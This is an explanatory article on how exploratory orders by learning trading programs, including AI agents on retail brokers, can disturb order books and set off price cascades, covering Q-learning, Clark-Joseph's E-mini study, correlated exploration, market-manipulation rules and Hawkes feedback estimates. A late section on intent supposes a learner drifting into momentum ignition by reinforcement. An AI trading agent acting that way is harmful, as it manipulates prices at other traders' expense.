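# Exploration by learning agents in shared markets, and how it can set off cascades

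## Markets, learning programs and the need to explore

A program that learns by trial and error is exploring when it takes an action to find out the result, rather than because that action currently looks best. In a financial market, a program explores by placing real orders. These can move the price that other programs trade on, so one program's experiment can change trading conditions for everyone else. The disturbance usually passes in a moment, but automated trading has also produced very large disturbances, such as the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Understanding how a small order could lead to a large price movement requires knowing how an exchange turns orders into prices and why a learning program places orders whose results it cannot predict.

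### The order book

Most stock and futures exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, an electronic list of the offers that traders have made and not yet withdrawn. A trader who is willing to wait sends an order with a price attached, for example to buy 200 shares at no more than $100.00. If nobody will sell at that price, the order rests in the book until a seller comes along or the trader cancels it. At some moment the book for an invented share might look like this:

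| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| $100.05 | | 500 |
| $100.03 | | 300 |
| $100.02 | | 200 |
| $100.00 | 200 | |
| $99.99 | 300 | |
| $99.97 | 500 | |

The best bid, the highest price that any buyer offers, is $100.00. The best ask, the lowest price that any seller will accept, is $100.02. The two-cent gap between them is the spread, and the midpoint, $100.01, is often used as "the price" when no trade is taking place.

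A trader in a hurry sends an order that trades immediately against the orders resting in the book. If someone sells 100 shares this way, the buyer at $100.00 takes them all, 100 shares of that buyer's order remain, and the best bid doesn't change. If someone instead sells 600 shares, starting from the full table, the first 200 go at $100.00, the next 300 at $99.99 and the last 100 at $99.97. The seller receives an average of $99.99 a share, for a total of $59,994, which is $12 less than the 600 shares would have fetched at the midpoint. The order also uses up two price levels, so the best bid falls to $99.97 and the spread grows from two cents to five.

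Price impact is the change in price that an order causes, here a fall of three cents in the best bid. Its size depends on the book as much as on the order. If the book had held ten times as many shares at every level, the buyers at $100.00 would have absorbed all 600 shares and the best bid would not have moved. Traders call such a market more liquid. Liquidity is how much one can trade quickly without moving the price far. It comes largely from resting orders, which their owners can cancel in a fraction of a second, so a market that could absorb 600 shares at ten o'clock may not be able to a minute later.

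Many of those resting orders belong to market makers, traders who stand ready to buy and sell and earn the difference between the two prices. A market maker who buys 100 shares at $100.00 and sells them at $100.02 makes $2. The risk is that the price falls between the two trades. If the 600-share sale arrives while the market maker still holds the 100 shares, the best bid will drop to three cents below what it paid. Market makers therefore constantly adjust their orders, lowering their prices after a wave of selling, widening the spread when prices swing sharply, and sometimes withdrawing altogether. Programs do nearly all of this work on modern exchanges. Such a program is one kind of automated responder, meaning a program whose orders depend on recent prices, volumes or the orders of others, whether or not it learns.

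### Fixed rules and learners

The simplest automated responder follows a rule that a person wrote, such as selling if the price has dropped by one percent in five minutes. The rule may be elaborate and may have been fitted to years of price data, but once the program is running, it always treats the same situation in the same way. A learner changes its behaviour based on the results of its earlier actions. Goldstein makes the same distinction in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum. Algorithmic trading has been common for years, but programs that find their own strategies through reinforcement learning are new. These programs try different actions in different situations and update an estimate of what works.

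Goldstein and two co-authors use a form of reinforcement learning called Q-learning in their experiments, and it is simple enough to write out in full. The learner keeps a table with one row for each situation, or state, and one column for each action. Take a toy trader with three states (the price has just risen, fallen or stayed put) and three actions (buy 100 shares, sell 100, do nothing). Its table has nine entries. Each entry, written Q(s, a), is the learner's current estimate of the total future profit from taking action a in state s. After every action the learner observes a reward r and a new state s′, and it revises one entry:

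Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × best Q in state s′)

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the learner gives a new experience relative to its previous estimate. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much later profits count relative to immediate ones. Suppose the entry for buying after a fall is $2.00, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. The trader buys, loses $3.00, and arrives in a state whose best entry is $1.00. The new experience gives a value of −3.00 + 0.9 × 1.00 = −$2.10, so the entry falls to 0.9 × 2.00 + 0.1 × (−2.10) = $1.59, which is still positive. With a higher α, the learner would notice a real change in the market sooner but would also be quicker to mistake bad luck for one.

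The reward is a single number that combines the general movement of the market, the price impact of the learner's own order, and other traders' responses. The update rule cannot separate these effects.

Programs with too many possible states for a table use a neural network to estimate the values. Agents can also be built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes a loop in which such an agent takes in market information, stores experiences, reasons about a decision, trades and learns from the outcome. It can learn through further training of the model or, with the model unchanged, by writing notes on past trades into a memory that it consults before the next one. An agent that learns only from its notes still counts as a learner here. A language model that receives the same instructions each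 morning and keeps no record of results is closer to a fixed rule, although its decisions are rather unpredictable.

### Why a learner has to explore

The update rule does not specify which action to take. The obvious policy, always picking the action with the highest entry, can fail badly. Suppose a trader in a single state chooses between a cautious strategy, which earns $2 on average, and a bold one, which earns $5 on average but varies a good deal. Both entries start at zero, α is 0.5, and γ is zero. The trader tries the bold strategy on a bad day and loses $10, so that entry drops to −$5. It then tries the cautious strategy and earns $2, which raises that entry to $1. The trader now picks the cautious strategy every time because its entry is higher, and the bold entry stays at −$5 because an entry changes only when the trader takes the corresponding action. Two average days with the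 bold strategy would have raised its entry to zero and then to $2.50, higher than the cautious entry can reach on its average results.

Learners correct overestimates more readily than underestimates. If luck had made the bold strategy look too good, the trader would have kept using it and corrected the estimate from the results. When bad luck makes a strategy look worse than it is, the learner stops using it and so doesn't gather the evidence that would correct the mistake.

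Programmers usually deal with this in one of two ways. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, the learner takes the best-looking action most of the time, but with a small probability ε (epsilon) it picks an action at random. With ε at 0.1 and two actions, the learner tries the neglected strategy in about one decision out of twenty, so the trader above would need some forty decisions on average to collect the two trials that could change its ranking. The rule is crude because it gives a hopeless action the same chance as one that is nearly as good as the favourite.

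The other method makes the choice probabilities depend on the estimates themselves. The learner picks action a with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where τ (tau) is called the temperature. If two actions have estimated values of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives the action with the higher estimate a 73 percent chance and the other 27 percent. At a temperature of 0.25 the split is about 98 to 2, and at 10 it is close to even. Actions with low estimates get fewer trials, which is an advantage when a trial costs money. Language models choose their words by the same formula, so an agent built on one may act differently in identical circumstances. That variation counts as exploration only if some part of the agent records the result and uses it.

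The learner usually explores less over time. Goldstein describes an exploration rate that decays as the learner's predictions become more reliable. This makes sense if what it learned early on remains true, and Q-learning has a mathematical guarantee of this kind. In an environment with fixed probabilities, a learner that keeps trying every action in every state, and lowers its learning rate at a suitable pace, will arrive at the correct values. Real programs explore far less than this guarantee requires. In some of the experiments Goldstein reports, where random trading made results very noisy, the learners dropped aggressive strategies after a few bad experiences, much as the toy trader did.

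A market with several learners also violates the guarantee's other condition, that the environment stays fixed. Suppose one learner has found that it can earn the two-cent spread by bidding $100.00 and offering at $100.02. Another learner, experimenting, discovers that a bid of $100.01 gets it to the front of the queue. The first learner's orders now fill less often, and its estimates are out of date. When it adapts, its rival's estimates go out of date too. Goldstein argues that studying each algorithm in isolation is not enough, because each one learns from an environment made up of the others. Goldstein adds that theorists have not established, for such learners, the notions of equilibrium they use for rational human traders.

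This leaves the designer with an awkward choice about how long a learner should explore. A learner that has stopped cannot discover that a strategy it rejected last year would be profitable today. But if it continues, it will keep placing exploratory orders, which are orders placed at least partly to learn how the market responds, and each one adds a small unexplained event to the data the other learners are learning from.

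### Where AI agents trade in late 2026

The share of today's trading done by learning programs is not publicly known. Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which market participants use which algorithms, which is why work on learning traders consists mostly of simulations. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported in November that professional traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships.

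Individual investors have moved faster. In late May, Robinhood, a US retail broker, opened its platform to customers' own AI agents. The agents connect through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets authorised agents use outside data and services. Customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for their agents by early July, according to The Information. On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced that over 150,000 customers had opened agentic trading accounts, and 150,000 is the figure most often repeated since July. That is about half of one percent of the firm's customers, based on the total of roughly 29 million given in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026).

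Robinhood says that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts describes this as agents "transacting" on the platform, but the tools include dozens of sources of market data. An agent that looks up a price 200 times and buys once has used the tools 201 times. The figure shows how closely agents watch the market, but it is a poor measure of how much they trade.

The September announcement also introduced agents inside Robinhood's ordinary app, for customers with no technical skill. These agents can use only the money in a dedicated account, and customers must approve each trade unless they turn that setting off. A planned feature, Loops, will let an agent repeat a strategy around the clock. Agentic trading was among the leading themes of the company's third-quarter earnings call, according to PYMNTS's *Robinhood Looks Beyond Crypto to Banking and Agentic Trading* (2026). Robinhood's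 cryptocurrency revenue fell by 55 percent that quarter. Its rivals eToro, Public and Coinbase also let customers connect their own agents.

Other retail traders build agents from scratch. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, describe people with minimal programming expertise who build trading agents by prompting AI coding tools and then run them with real money. Because there are few free data sources, most of these agents read the same handful of feeds. The owners share their returns online but not their designs, so outsiders cannot tell which agents learn from their results.

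Many of them are automated responders in any case. At the May launch, Robinhood (2026) suggested using an agent to buy stocks that have fallen unusually far and sell them when they return to their average. Such an agent would respond to the 600-share sale in the example, if at all, by buying, which would help the price recover. An agent that instead sells whatever has begun to fall would push the best bid below $99.97 and give the next program a larger fall to react to. A cascade is a chain of automated responses in which each one triggers the next. The same exploratory order could start a cascade in a market full of such sellers but have no lasting effect in a market full of buyers.

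## What one exploratory order costs, teaches and disturbs

Professional traders appear to have placed exploratory orders years before retail investors had AI agents. In *Exploratory Trading*, Clark-Joseph (2012) found signs of such orders in the market for E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Public data on that market show orders and trades but not who sent them. Clark-Joseph used records at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator, which link orders, changes and cancellations to individual accounts and time them to the millisecond. The sample runs from 17 September to 1 November 2010.

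### Eight traders who lost money on small orders

Of the 41,778 accounts that traded the main contract in those weeks, Clark-Joseph classed 30 as high-frequency traders, which traded in enormous volume but never built up a large position. These 30 took part in 46.7 percent of all trading and together earned about $1.5 million a day before fees. Nearly half of their volume came from orders that traded immediately against resting orders. Such orders are expensive because the trader pays the spread instead of earning it. The E-mini spread was almost always $12.50 per contract, so to break even, the price had to move in the trader's favor by half the spread, $6.25, plus a fee of 10 to 16 cents.

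Eight of the 30 managed this consistently. After their immediate orders, the price moved in their favour by an average of $7.65 per contract, compared with $3.19 for traders outside the high-frequency group. But all eight lost money on their smallest orders. On orders of ten contracts or fewer, the favourable move averaged about $3.50, which left a loss of nearly $3 per contract. Orders of 20 contracts or fewer made up 61 percent of the immediate orders these traders sent but less than 5 percent of the volume. They cost each trader about $7,150 a day, or 7 percent of its daily profit.

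More than half of the small orders took the trader further from a zero position, and the smallest of these also lost money. The pattern therefore isn't explained by traders accepting losses to get rid of positions they no longer want. Clark-Joseph proposes that the traders were paying for information. If so, the market's response to a small order should help predict how well the same trader does on its next large order. It should help little in predicting other traders' results, because they can't tell whose order it was.

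To test this, Clark-Joseph looked at how the order book changed between each small order and the next immediate order from any trader. After a small purchase, for example, sellers might replace the offers it had used up, or more sellers might withdraw. Clark-Joseph recorded each response as favourable or not and added it to a statistical forecast that already used public data, including the response to the latest small order from any trader. For the eight traders, adding the response to their own latest small order explained significantly more of their earnings on larger orders, while for everyone else it added little or nothing. The eight also acted as if they were using the information, sending orders about 12 percent larger for the same forecast price move when the response to their own last small order had been favourable.

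The improvement was small, at less than one cent per contract. The evidence that the small orders paid for themselves is weaker than the evidence that they provided private information. For orders of up to ten contracts, the extra earnings that Clark-Joseph could explain came to 4.5 percent of what the orders had cost. However, much of the benefit would come from avoiding bad trades, which doesn't appear in a trader's earnings. In a simulated trading strategy that counted avoided losses, the information was worth about 15 percent more than it cost, but the simulation pooled the responses to all eight traders' small orders, which no single trader could have done. The records also don't show how the programs chose their orders, so the motive is an inference.

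Traders also learned from large orders. When Clark-Joseph raised the size limit from 20 contracts to as many as 90, the added orders were profitable on average, and the response to a trader's own orders explained even more of its later earnings. Exploration is therefore often a by-product of ordinary trading. A regulator who looked only for small loss-making orders would miss much of it.

### What a probe is worth

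In Clark-Joseph's two-period model, the only uncertainty that matters is how other traders' resting orders will change after a trade. After a purchase, sellers replace the used-up offers if supply is ample, but withdraw further offers if it is thin. The order book looks the same in both cases until someone trades. Profits are in ticks, the smallest price steps, each worth $12.50 per E-mini contract.

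Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that supply is thin. In the second period there is a 0.6 chance of a wave of buying that the trader can see coming. The wave raises the price by one tick if supply is thin and has no effect if supply is ample. Trading costs 0.7 ticks per contract, and the trader can trade at most 100 contracts. If it buys all 100 without knowing the state of supply, it gains 30 ticks with probability 0.3 and loses 70 with probability 0.7. Its expected loss is 40 ticks, so it stays out and earns nothing.

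Now let the trader buy a single contract in the first period and watch the book. On average this probe loses its trading cost of 0.7 ticks. It reveals whether supply is thin, so the trader can buy 100 contracts only when supply is thin and demand is on its way. Both hold with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the trade then earns 30 ticks, for an expected gain of 5.4. After the cost of the probe the trader is ahead by 4.7 ticks, or $58.75. In general the expected gain from probing is

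N × v × u × (1 − α) − α

where N is the limit on contracts, v the chance of predictable demand, u the chance of thin supply and α the trading cost per contract. The formula holds when α is larger than u, so that trading without the information would lose money.

With these numbers, 82 percent of probes lead to no further trade. The trader can't save money by waiting until demand is visible before probing. Clark-Joseph estimates that it takes 15 to 40 milliseconds for an order to trade, for others to react and for news of their reactions to come back, and by then others would have taken the opportunity. A trader limited to 12 contracts would expect to gain only 0.65 ticks from a probe that costs 0.7, so it would do better not to send it. An epsilon-greedy learner doesn't compare the expected gain with the cost before it probes.

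A trader may pay for a probe even though other traders' orders are free to watch, because an onlooker doesn't know why an order arrived. Suppose good news reaches several traders at once, and one buys while others cancel their offers to sell. The book thins after the purchase, but the purchase didn't cause it. The trader who bought knows whether news prompted the order. Clark-Joseph compares this trader to a driver whose traffic light turns green as the car pulls up, and the onlooker to a pedestrian watching. The light may have sensed the car, or a timer may have set both the car's arrival and the green light. The driver knows whether the car just pulled out of a parking space, which would rule out the timer.

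In the model, a trader who sends a probe and then sees the book thin is certain that supply is thin. An onlooker can be much less sure. Suppose half of other traders' orders follow from news of this kind, after which the book thins whatever the state of supply. An onlooker who sees a purchase and then a thinning book should raise the probability of thin supply from 30 percent to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7), or 46 percent. Buying is profitable only above 70 percent, so the onlooker still stays out.

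A learner that trades at random knows that nothing in the market prompted its order. Other participants can't distinguish a random order from an informed one, so a cautious market maker may adjust its prices in response to a trade that carried no information.

### Price impact takes many orders to learn

In the model, one contract reveals everything. Real prices also move for other reasons, so a trader that wants to know its price impact has to detect a small effect among those movements. *Adaptive Execution* (Park and Van Roy, 2012) studies a trader that estimates its impact while it trades. Each price change in that paper's model has four parts: a part that the trader can forecast from public data, a permanent impact proportional to its own order, a temporary impact that fades, and random noise. The trader can learn the forecastable part by watching prices, but it has to trade to learn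 its impact.

In their simulations, one order's effect on the price is small compared with the market's random moves. The share costs $50 and the trader sends an order every five minutes. With the values they chose, an order for 100,000 shares immediately moves the price by 2.3 cents, and all but 0.2 cents of that fades, with half-lives between 7.5 and 45 minutes. The typical random move over five minutes is 3.6 cents. By a rough calculation that ignores the overlap between one order's impact and the next, the trader would need about 240 such orders to estimate the immediate impact to within 10 percent. Orders a tenth as large would each disturb the market less, but the trader would need a hundred times as many for the same precision.

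The obvious method is to estimate the impact by regression on past trades, treat the estimate as correct, and trade accordingly. The orders vary in size and direction as forecasts change from period to period, so the trader learns from them without deliberately experimenting. But if chance makes the impact look larger than it is, the trader sends smaller orders. Their effects are harder to distinguish from noise, so the mistake takes a long time to correct. The toy trader who gave up the bold strategy after one bad day had much the same problem.

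Park and Van Roy made two changes. They added a penalty to the regression that pulls the trader's estimates of its impact towards zero. A trader that thinks its impact is small places larger orders, which show sooner whether the estimate was wrong. They also let the trader revise its estimate only once its past orders have varied enough to support a confident revision. The trader explores by trading more heavily than its unadjusted estimate would recommend, rather than by placing random orders.

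They measured the cost as regret, the shortfall from the profit of a trader that knew the true impact from the start. They proved that expected regret under their method grows no faster than the square of the logarithm of time. That square rises only fourfold between a thousand periods and a million, so most of the cost comes early. In 600 simulated runs of about 38 trading days each, the method did significantly better than the plain regression. After 32 days its orders were within about 3 percent of the ideal ones, by their error measure. They also tried an algorithm that explores more aggressively by assuming the most favourable impact consistent with the data. It did worse than the plain regression, because ordinary trading already supplied most of the variation that the extra exploration was meant to produce.

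All of this assumes the noise is unrelated to the trader's own orders. That is a fair approximation when the market has only one learner, but when a hundred learners run similar experiments, part of each one's noise consists of the others' orders.

### Experiments that disturb one another

Statisticians call it interference when treating one participant in a trial changes another's results. Researchers running medical trials can usually ignore it, because a pill given to one patient doesn't affect the others. In a market, interference is normal because participants compete for the same customers and trade at the same prices.

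At a hypothetical ride-hailing company, 100 drivers share 1,000 trips a day at $10 a trip, so each driver makes $100 a day. The company raises the rate to $12 for two drivers, whose income rises to about $120, and concludes that a higher rate would attract many more drivers. It then raises the rate for everyone. Another 15 drivers sign on, but the number of trips stays the same, so each driver now gets 8.7 trips and earns $104. The trial correctly measured the effect of raising two drivers' rate while the rest of the market stayed the same, but the company wanted to know the effect of raising everyone's.

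Wager and Xu (2019), in *Experimenting in Equilibrium*, give a similar example from education. A trial that offers a college subsidy to a few students will overstate what a national subsidy would achieve, because a large increase in graduates would reduce the extra pay that a degree brings. James Heckman and colleagues discussed a setting in 1998 in which estimates that ignored this effect were wrong by a factor of about ten.

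*Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2021) separates the direct effect of a treatment on the participant who receives it from its indirect effect on others through the market price. Standard methods generally recover only the direct effect. That may be enough for a lone trader with a new strategy, but a company that tests a strategy on a few AI agents and then installs it on 100,000 also needs to know the indirect effect, because each agent will trade in a market full of others using the same strategy.

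Wager and Xu propose a remedy for a platform that sets the payments to a large number of suppliers. It flips a coin for each supplier and pays slightly more or slightly less than the standard rate p:

payment to supplier i = p + ζ × (+1 or −1)

Here ζ (zeta) is the small amount by which each supplier's payment is raised or cut. The raises and cuts nearly cancel. With 10,000 suppliers, the number of raises typically differs from the number of cuts by 100, so if ζ is 0.5, the average payment shifts by only 0.005. Total supply hardly changes, so the platform can measure the direct effect of payment on how individual suppliers behave. To work out the effect of changing everyone's payment, it uses a model of how much work each supplier gets when more of them compete for it.

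In their simulation, the platform started at a payment of 30 and soon settled near 17, close to the best value. They compared this with changing everyone's payment at once, to a random value between 10 and 30 each day. This also gave a reasonable final estimate but cost far more, because the platform spent many days paying badly chosen rates. The changes had to be large because daily swings in demand would hide the effect of a small one.

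The remedy only partly carries over to financial markets. Wager and Xu's platform designs all the experiments and knows how its marketplace matches supply with demand. Traders on an exchange are rivals and don't tell each other what they are testing. But a broker that runs thousands of customers' agents, or a company whose software many traders use, could at least arrange for its own agents' experiments to cancel out. This would depend on the agents' coin flips being independent.

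### When exploration adds up

Suppose 100 learners each send 50 exploratory orders of 200 shares, and each order is equally likely to be a purchase or a sale. Together they trade a million shares. If all 5,000 choices are independent, purchases and sales largely cancel, and the standard deviation of the net flow (purchases minus sales) is 200 × √5,000, or about 14,000 shares. If the learners all make the same choice each time, there are only 50 independent choices of 20,000 shares each, and the standard deviation is 20,000 × √50, or about 141,000 shares.

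It is more plausible that the learners' choices are partly correlated. If c is the correlation between any two learners' choices in the same round, the typical net flow is 200 × √(5,000 × (1 + 99c)). The correlation also distorts what they learn. Suppose the price moves in proportion to the net flow, and each learner estimates its own impact by comparing price changes after its purchases with those after its sales. Its estimate will on average be 1 + 99c times its true impact, because it attributes to its own order the effect of the orders that tend to accompany it.

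| Correlation between learners' choices | Typical net flow (shares) | Estimated impact as a multiple of true impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14,000 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 47,000 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 141,000 | 100 |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 more than triples the net flow and makes each learner's estimate of its impact almost eleven times too high. By Park and Van Roy's reasoning, traders that overestimate their impact will trade less. The disturbance would shrink after a while, but the learners would be slow to discover their mistake.

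Agents could make identical choices by accident. Computers calculate "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, so copies of a program that start from the same seed produce the same sequence. A partial correlation is harder to prevent. A new version of a popular agent might reach every customer on the same morning and begin with a high exploration rate. Agents that read the same few data feeds might meet an unfamiliar situation at the same moment and all start experimenting. Nobody knows how large the correlation is in real markets. Limiting how much each agent may explore would reduce the total amount of exploration, but not the correlation.

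Timing adds to the effect, because identical learners send 20,000 shares to the same side of the book at once, while independent learners produce a typical imbalance of 2,000 shares in a single round. How far the price then moves depends on the feedback gain, which is the size of the next price move as a fraction of the one that provoked it. Clark-Joseph's paper ends with a related caution that traders who buy ahead of predictable demand could destabilise prices if other traders react to rising prices by buying more.

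### Probing and momentum ignition

Soon after Clark-Joseph's paper appeared, the brokerage firm Themis Trading treated exploratory trading as another name for momentum ignition. Its *“Exploratory Trading” and Momentum Ignition* (2012) used a definition of momentum ignition from the bank Credit Suisse, in which a trader builds a position, provokes others into trading so that the price moves, and then sells at a profit. The two practices can begin with the same kind of order, but they make money in different ways. An exploratory trader sends a small order first, takes a position only if the response is favourable, and profits from demand that would have arrived anyway. A trader who uses momentum ignition already has the position and needs others to react for it to make a profit.

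Clark-Joseph's model separates what an order reveals from what it causes by assuming that the trader's orders don't move the price or affect later demand. Both assumptions are reasonable for an order of ten contracts in a market that traded about two million a day. But the statistical tests can't rule out that some small orders caused part of the price movement that followed, because an order that revealed thin supply would leave a similar record to one that drove sellers away.

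The line between exploration and manipulation is less obvious in European law, which counts some exploratory orders as possible signs of market manipulation. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2016) lists momentum ignition as one such sign, defined as orders likely to start or worsen a trend and to encourage others to extend it, so that the sender can open or close a position at a good price. But it also lists "ping orders", which are small orders sent to find out how much hidden trading interest there is, particularly on venues that don't display their orders, and "phishing", which means trading to uncover other participants' orders and then taking advantage of the information. The eight E-mini traders seem to have done something fairly close to phishing.

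Under *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), the law that the list supplements, authorities must take the listed indicators into account, but a listed practice is not necessarily manipulation. The offence requires something more, such as a misleading signal about supply or demand, an artificial price, or deception. An amendment took effect on 5 August 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on disclosures and trading under MAR published in OJ* (2026). The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) now let authorities assess these practices over periods shorter than a trading session, which matters most for algorithmic trading. The entries on ping orders, phishing and momentum ignition did not change.

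In the United States, CME Group, which runs the E-mini market, has its own ban on disruptive practices, Rule 575. Its guidance as of July is in *RA2608-5* (2026). The rule covers spoofing (placing orders intending to cancel them before they trade), flooding the market's systems with messages, and disorderly trading at the close, according to National Law Review's *CME Group Adopts New Disruptive Trading Practices Rule*. The small orders in Clark-Joseph's study traded immediately, so they were not spoofing. Intent is central to the rule, but the exchange may find it without an admission if the conduct was more likely than not meant to cause a prohibited disruption and had no justification, according to the original guidance quoted in National Law Review's *New CME Rule 575*.

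A test of intent is hard to apply to a learner. Suppose a learner sells a few hundred contracts at random while it holds a position that gains when prices fall. Automated responders sell too, the price drops, and the learner records a profit. Whether or not its order caused the others to sell, it raises its estimate of how profitable selling is in that situation. After enough repetitions the learner would be practising momentum ignition, although nobody programmed it to and its first order was an experiment.

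## How automated responses enlarge a small price move

The 600-share sale in the order-book example lowered the best bid by three cents. Suppose other programs respond by selling, and their sales lower the price by another 1.5 cents. If every later move is again half as large as the one before it, the falls are 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 cents and so on, and they add up to six cents. The feedback gain, g, is 0.5 here. If the first move is d, the total is

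T = d + gd + g²d + g³d + …

Everything after the first term is g times the total, so T = d + gT, which gives

T = d / (1 − g)

| Feedback gain g | Total after a three-cent fall | Moves needed to cover 90 percent of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 cents | 1 |
| 0.5 | 6 cents | 4 |
| 0.9 | 30 cents | 22 |
| 0.95 | 60 cents | 45 |
| 1 or more | no limit | |

The total fall is much more sensitive to g when g is already high. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.55 adds less than a cent to the fall, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the fall.

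### What raises and lowers the gain

The gain, g, is s × λ, where s is the number of shares that responders sell for each cent the price falls, after subtracting what others buy, and λ (lambda) is the number of cents the price falls for each share sold. In the example, 600 shares moved the best bid by three cents, so λ is 0.005. If responders sell 100 shares for each cent, g is 100 × 0.005 = 0.5.

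Trend followers add to s because they sell whatever has begun to fall. Stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price reaches a set level, also add to s, but unevenly. A stop-loss order at $99.95 does nothing while the price is $99.96, but if many investors have picked the same level, a further one-cent fall triggers all their orders at once. Traders who bought with borrowed money may also have to sell because their losses have used up the money they put in themselves.

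Bargain buyers reduce s. If they buy 40 shares for each cent of the fall while others sell 100, s is 60 and g drops to 0.3. If they buy more than the others sell, g is negative and the price recovers part of its first fall. With g at −0.5, a three-cent fall shrinks to two cents. Arbitrageurs, who buy an asset where it is cheap and sell a near-identical one where it is expensive, also support the market that has fallen. But they sell in the other market, so part of the fall moves there, as it did from futures to shares in the 2010 flash crash.

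Market makers affect λ. If they cancel half of the resting orders in the example, each sale moves the price about twice as far, and g rises from 0.5 to 1 even though the sellers behave as before. Market makers tend to cancel orders when prices swing sharply, which is one reason to expect g to rise when a market is under stress. A falling price also reaches more stop-loss levels and forces more borrowers to sell, while bargain buyers run out of money. An estimate of g from a calm week may therefore be far too low for a stressed market.

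### Two pricing programs and a book about flies

A feedback loop with a gain above 1 ran on Amazon in the spring of 2011. *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, on sale for more than $1.7 million each, while used copies started at $35.54.

Eisen, a biologist, followed the prices for over a week. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, which made profnath's copy slightly cheaper. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen suspected that bordeebook needed the markup because it didn't own the book and would have had to buy profnath's copy to fill an order.

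Over one full round, each price grew by a factor of

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684

or 26.8 percent. At one round a day, prices double in just under three days. Bordeebook's price was $3,536,675.57 when the pattern became clear to Eisen. Eight more rounds multiply that by 6.70, which gives about $23.7 million, and the price did peak at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. Somebody had evidently noticed.

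Each rise was 1.2684 times the one before, so g was 1.2684. At that value the sum grows without limit, so the formula for the total doesn't apply. Against a competitor with a fixed price, either program would have changed its price once and stopped. Two sellers using profnath's rule would have undercut each other by 0.17 percent at a time. The repeated rises came from the product of the two multipliers, which neither seller could work out without knowing the other's rule.

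Raising the price cost the sellers nothing, and the loop could continue without anyone buying a book. But in a financial market, each sale in a cascade needs a buyer. The cascade ends at the latest when the sellers have nothing left to sell, or when people with money decide the price is low enough.

### Estimating feedback from the timing of price changes

Eisen could work out both multipliers from a web page. On an exchange with thousands of participants, researchers have to infer feedback from the way price changes cluster in time. Many use a model that Alan Hawkes published in 1971 and that seismologists apply to earthquakes and their aftershocks. In a Hawkes model, events arrive at a rate that depends on earlier events:

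rate at time t = μ + the sum of φ(t − tᵢ) over all earlier events i

Here μ (mu) is the background rate, the rate at which outside causes such as news produce events. An event at time tᵢ raises the rate of events by φ (phi), which fades over time. The area under φ is the branching ratio n, the average number of further events that one event triggers directly. By the same sum as before, each outside event leads on average to 1/(1 − n) events, including itself. With ten outside events a minute and n = 0.8, the market produces an average of 50 events a minute, and earlier events trigger 40 of them. So n is also the share of events that earlier events trigger.

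The branching ratio, n, is similar to the feedback gain but not the same. In its simplest form, it counts events regardless of size or direction, so a fall that triggers a rebound raises n as much as a fall that triggers another fall. An n of 0.8 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the market makes falls five times larger. The method also counts any clustering as triggering, even when two traders are only reacting to the same news a second apart.

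Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, fitted the model to 24 million changes in the midpoint price of E-mini futures from January 1998 to August 2010. They used windows of 10 to 30 minutes and assumed that an event's influence fades exponentially. Their estimate of n was around 0.3 until mid-2000, reached 0.6 in 2002 and stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. They linked the rise to the growth of high-frequency trading. The method gave much lower values when they scattered each day's price changes at random across the day, so busier markets alone didn't explain the rise. The estimate stayed in its normal range during the sharp fall of 27 April 2010, when Standard & Poor's cut Greece's credit rating, but rose from 0.72 to 0.95 in the flash crash nine days later.

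Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, studied the same contract and found n close to 1 in every two-month period from 1998 to 2011. A branching ratio of 1 is the critical value, at which the expected number of events from a single trigger is infinite. Their model let an event's influence fade much more slowly, so that it could still trigger others days later. In their view, the market had become faster but no more self-driven. Many responses in 1998 came more than half an hour after the event that triggered them, which put them outside Filimonov and Sornette's windows, and by 2010 more responses fell inside. To test this, they generated artificial data with n fixed at 1 and shortened only the reaction times, as had happened in the real market. The short-window method gave estimates below 1 that rose over the years, much like the published ones.

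Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, added a shortcut that needs no assumption about how influence fades. It compares the average number of events in a long window with the variance of that number from window to window:

n ≈ 1 − √(mean / variance)

Without feedback or changes in the background rate, the mean and the variance are equal and n is zero. The review *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) reports that this method confirmed a stable value of n close to 1.

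The main objection is that changes in the underlying rate of events can be mistaken for feedback, as the shortcut shows. A market with no feedback might average 50 events in half of its windows and 150 in the other half. The mean is then 100 and the variance 2,600, so the formula gives n = 0.80 when the true value is zero. Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, showed that the full fitting method has the same fault. On artificial data that switched between calm and busy regimes, it gave values near 1 when the true value was zero. They rejected the claim that markets are always near criticality and stood by their own estimates.

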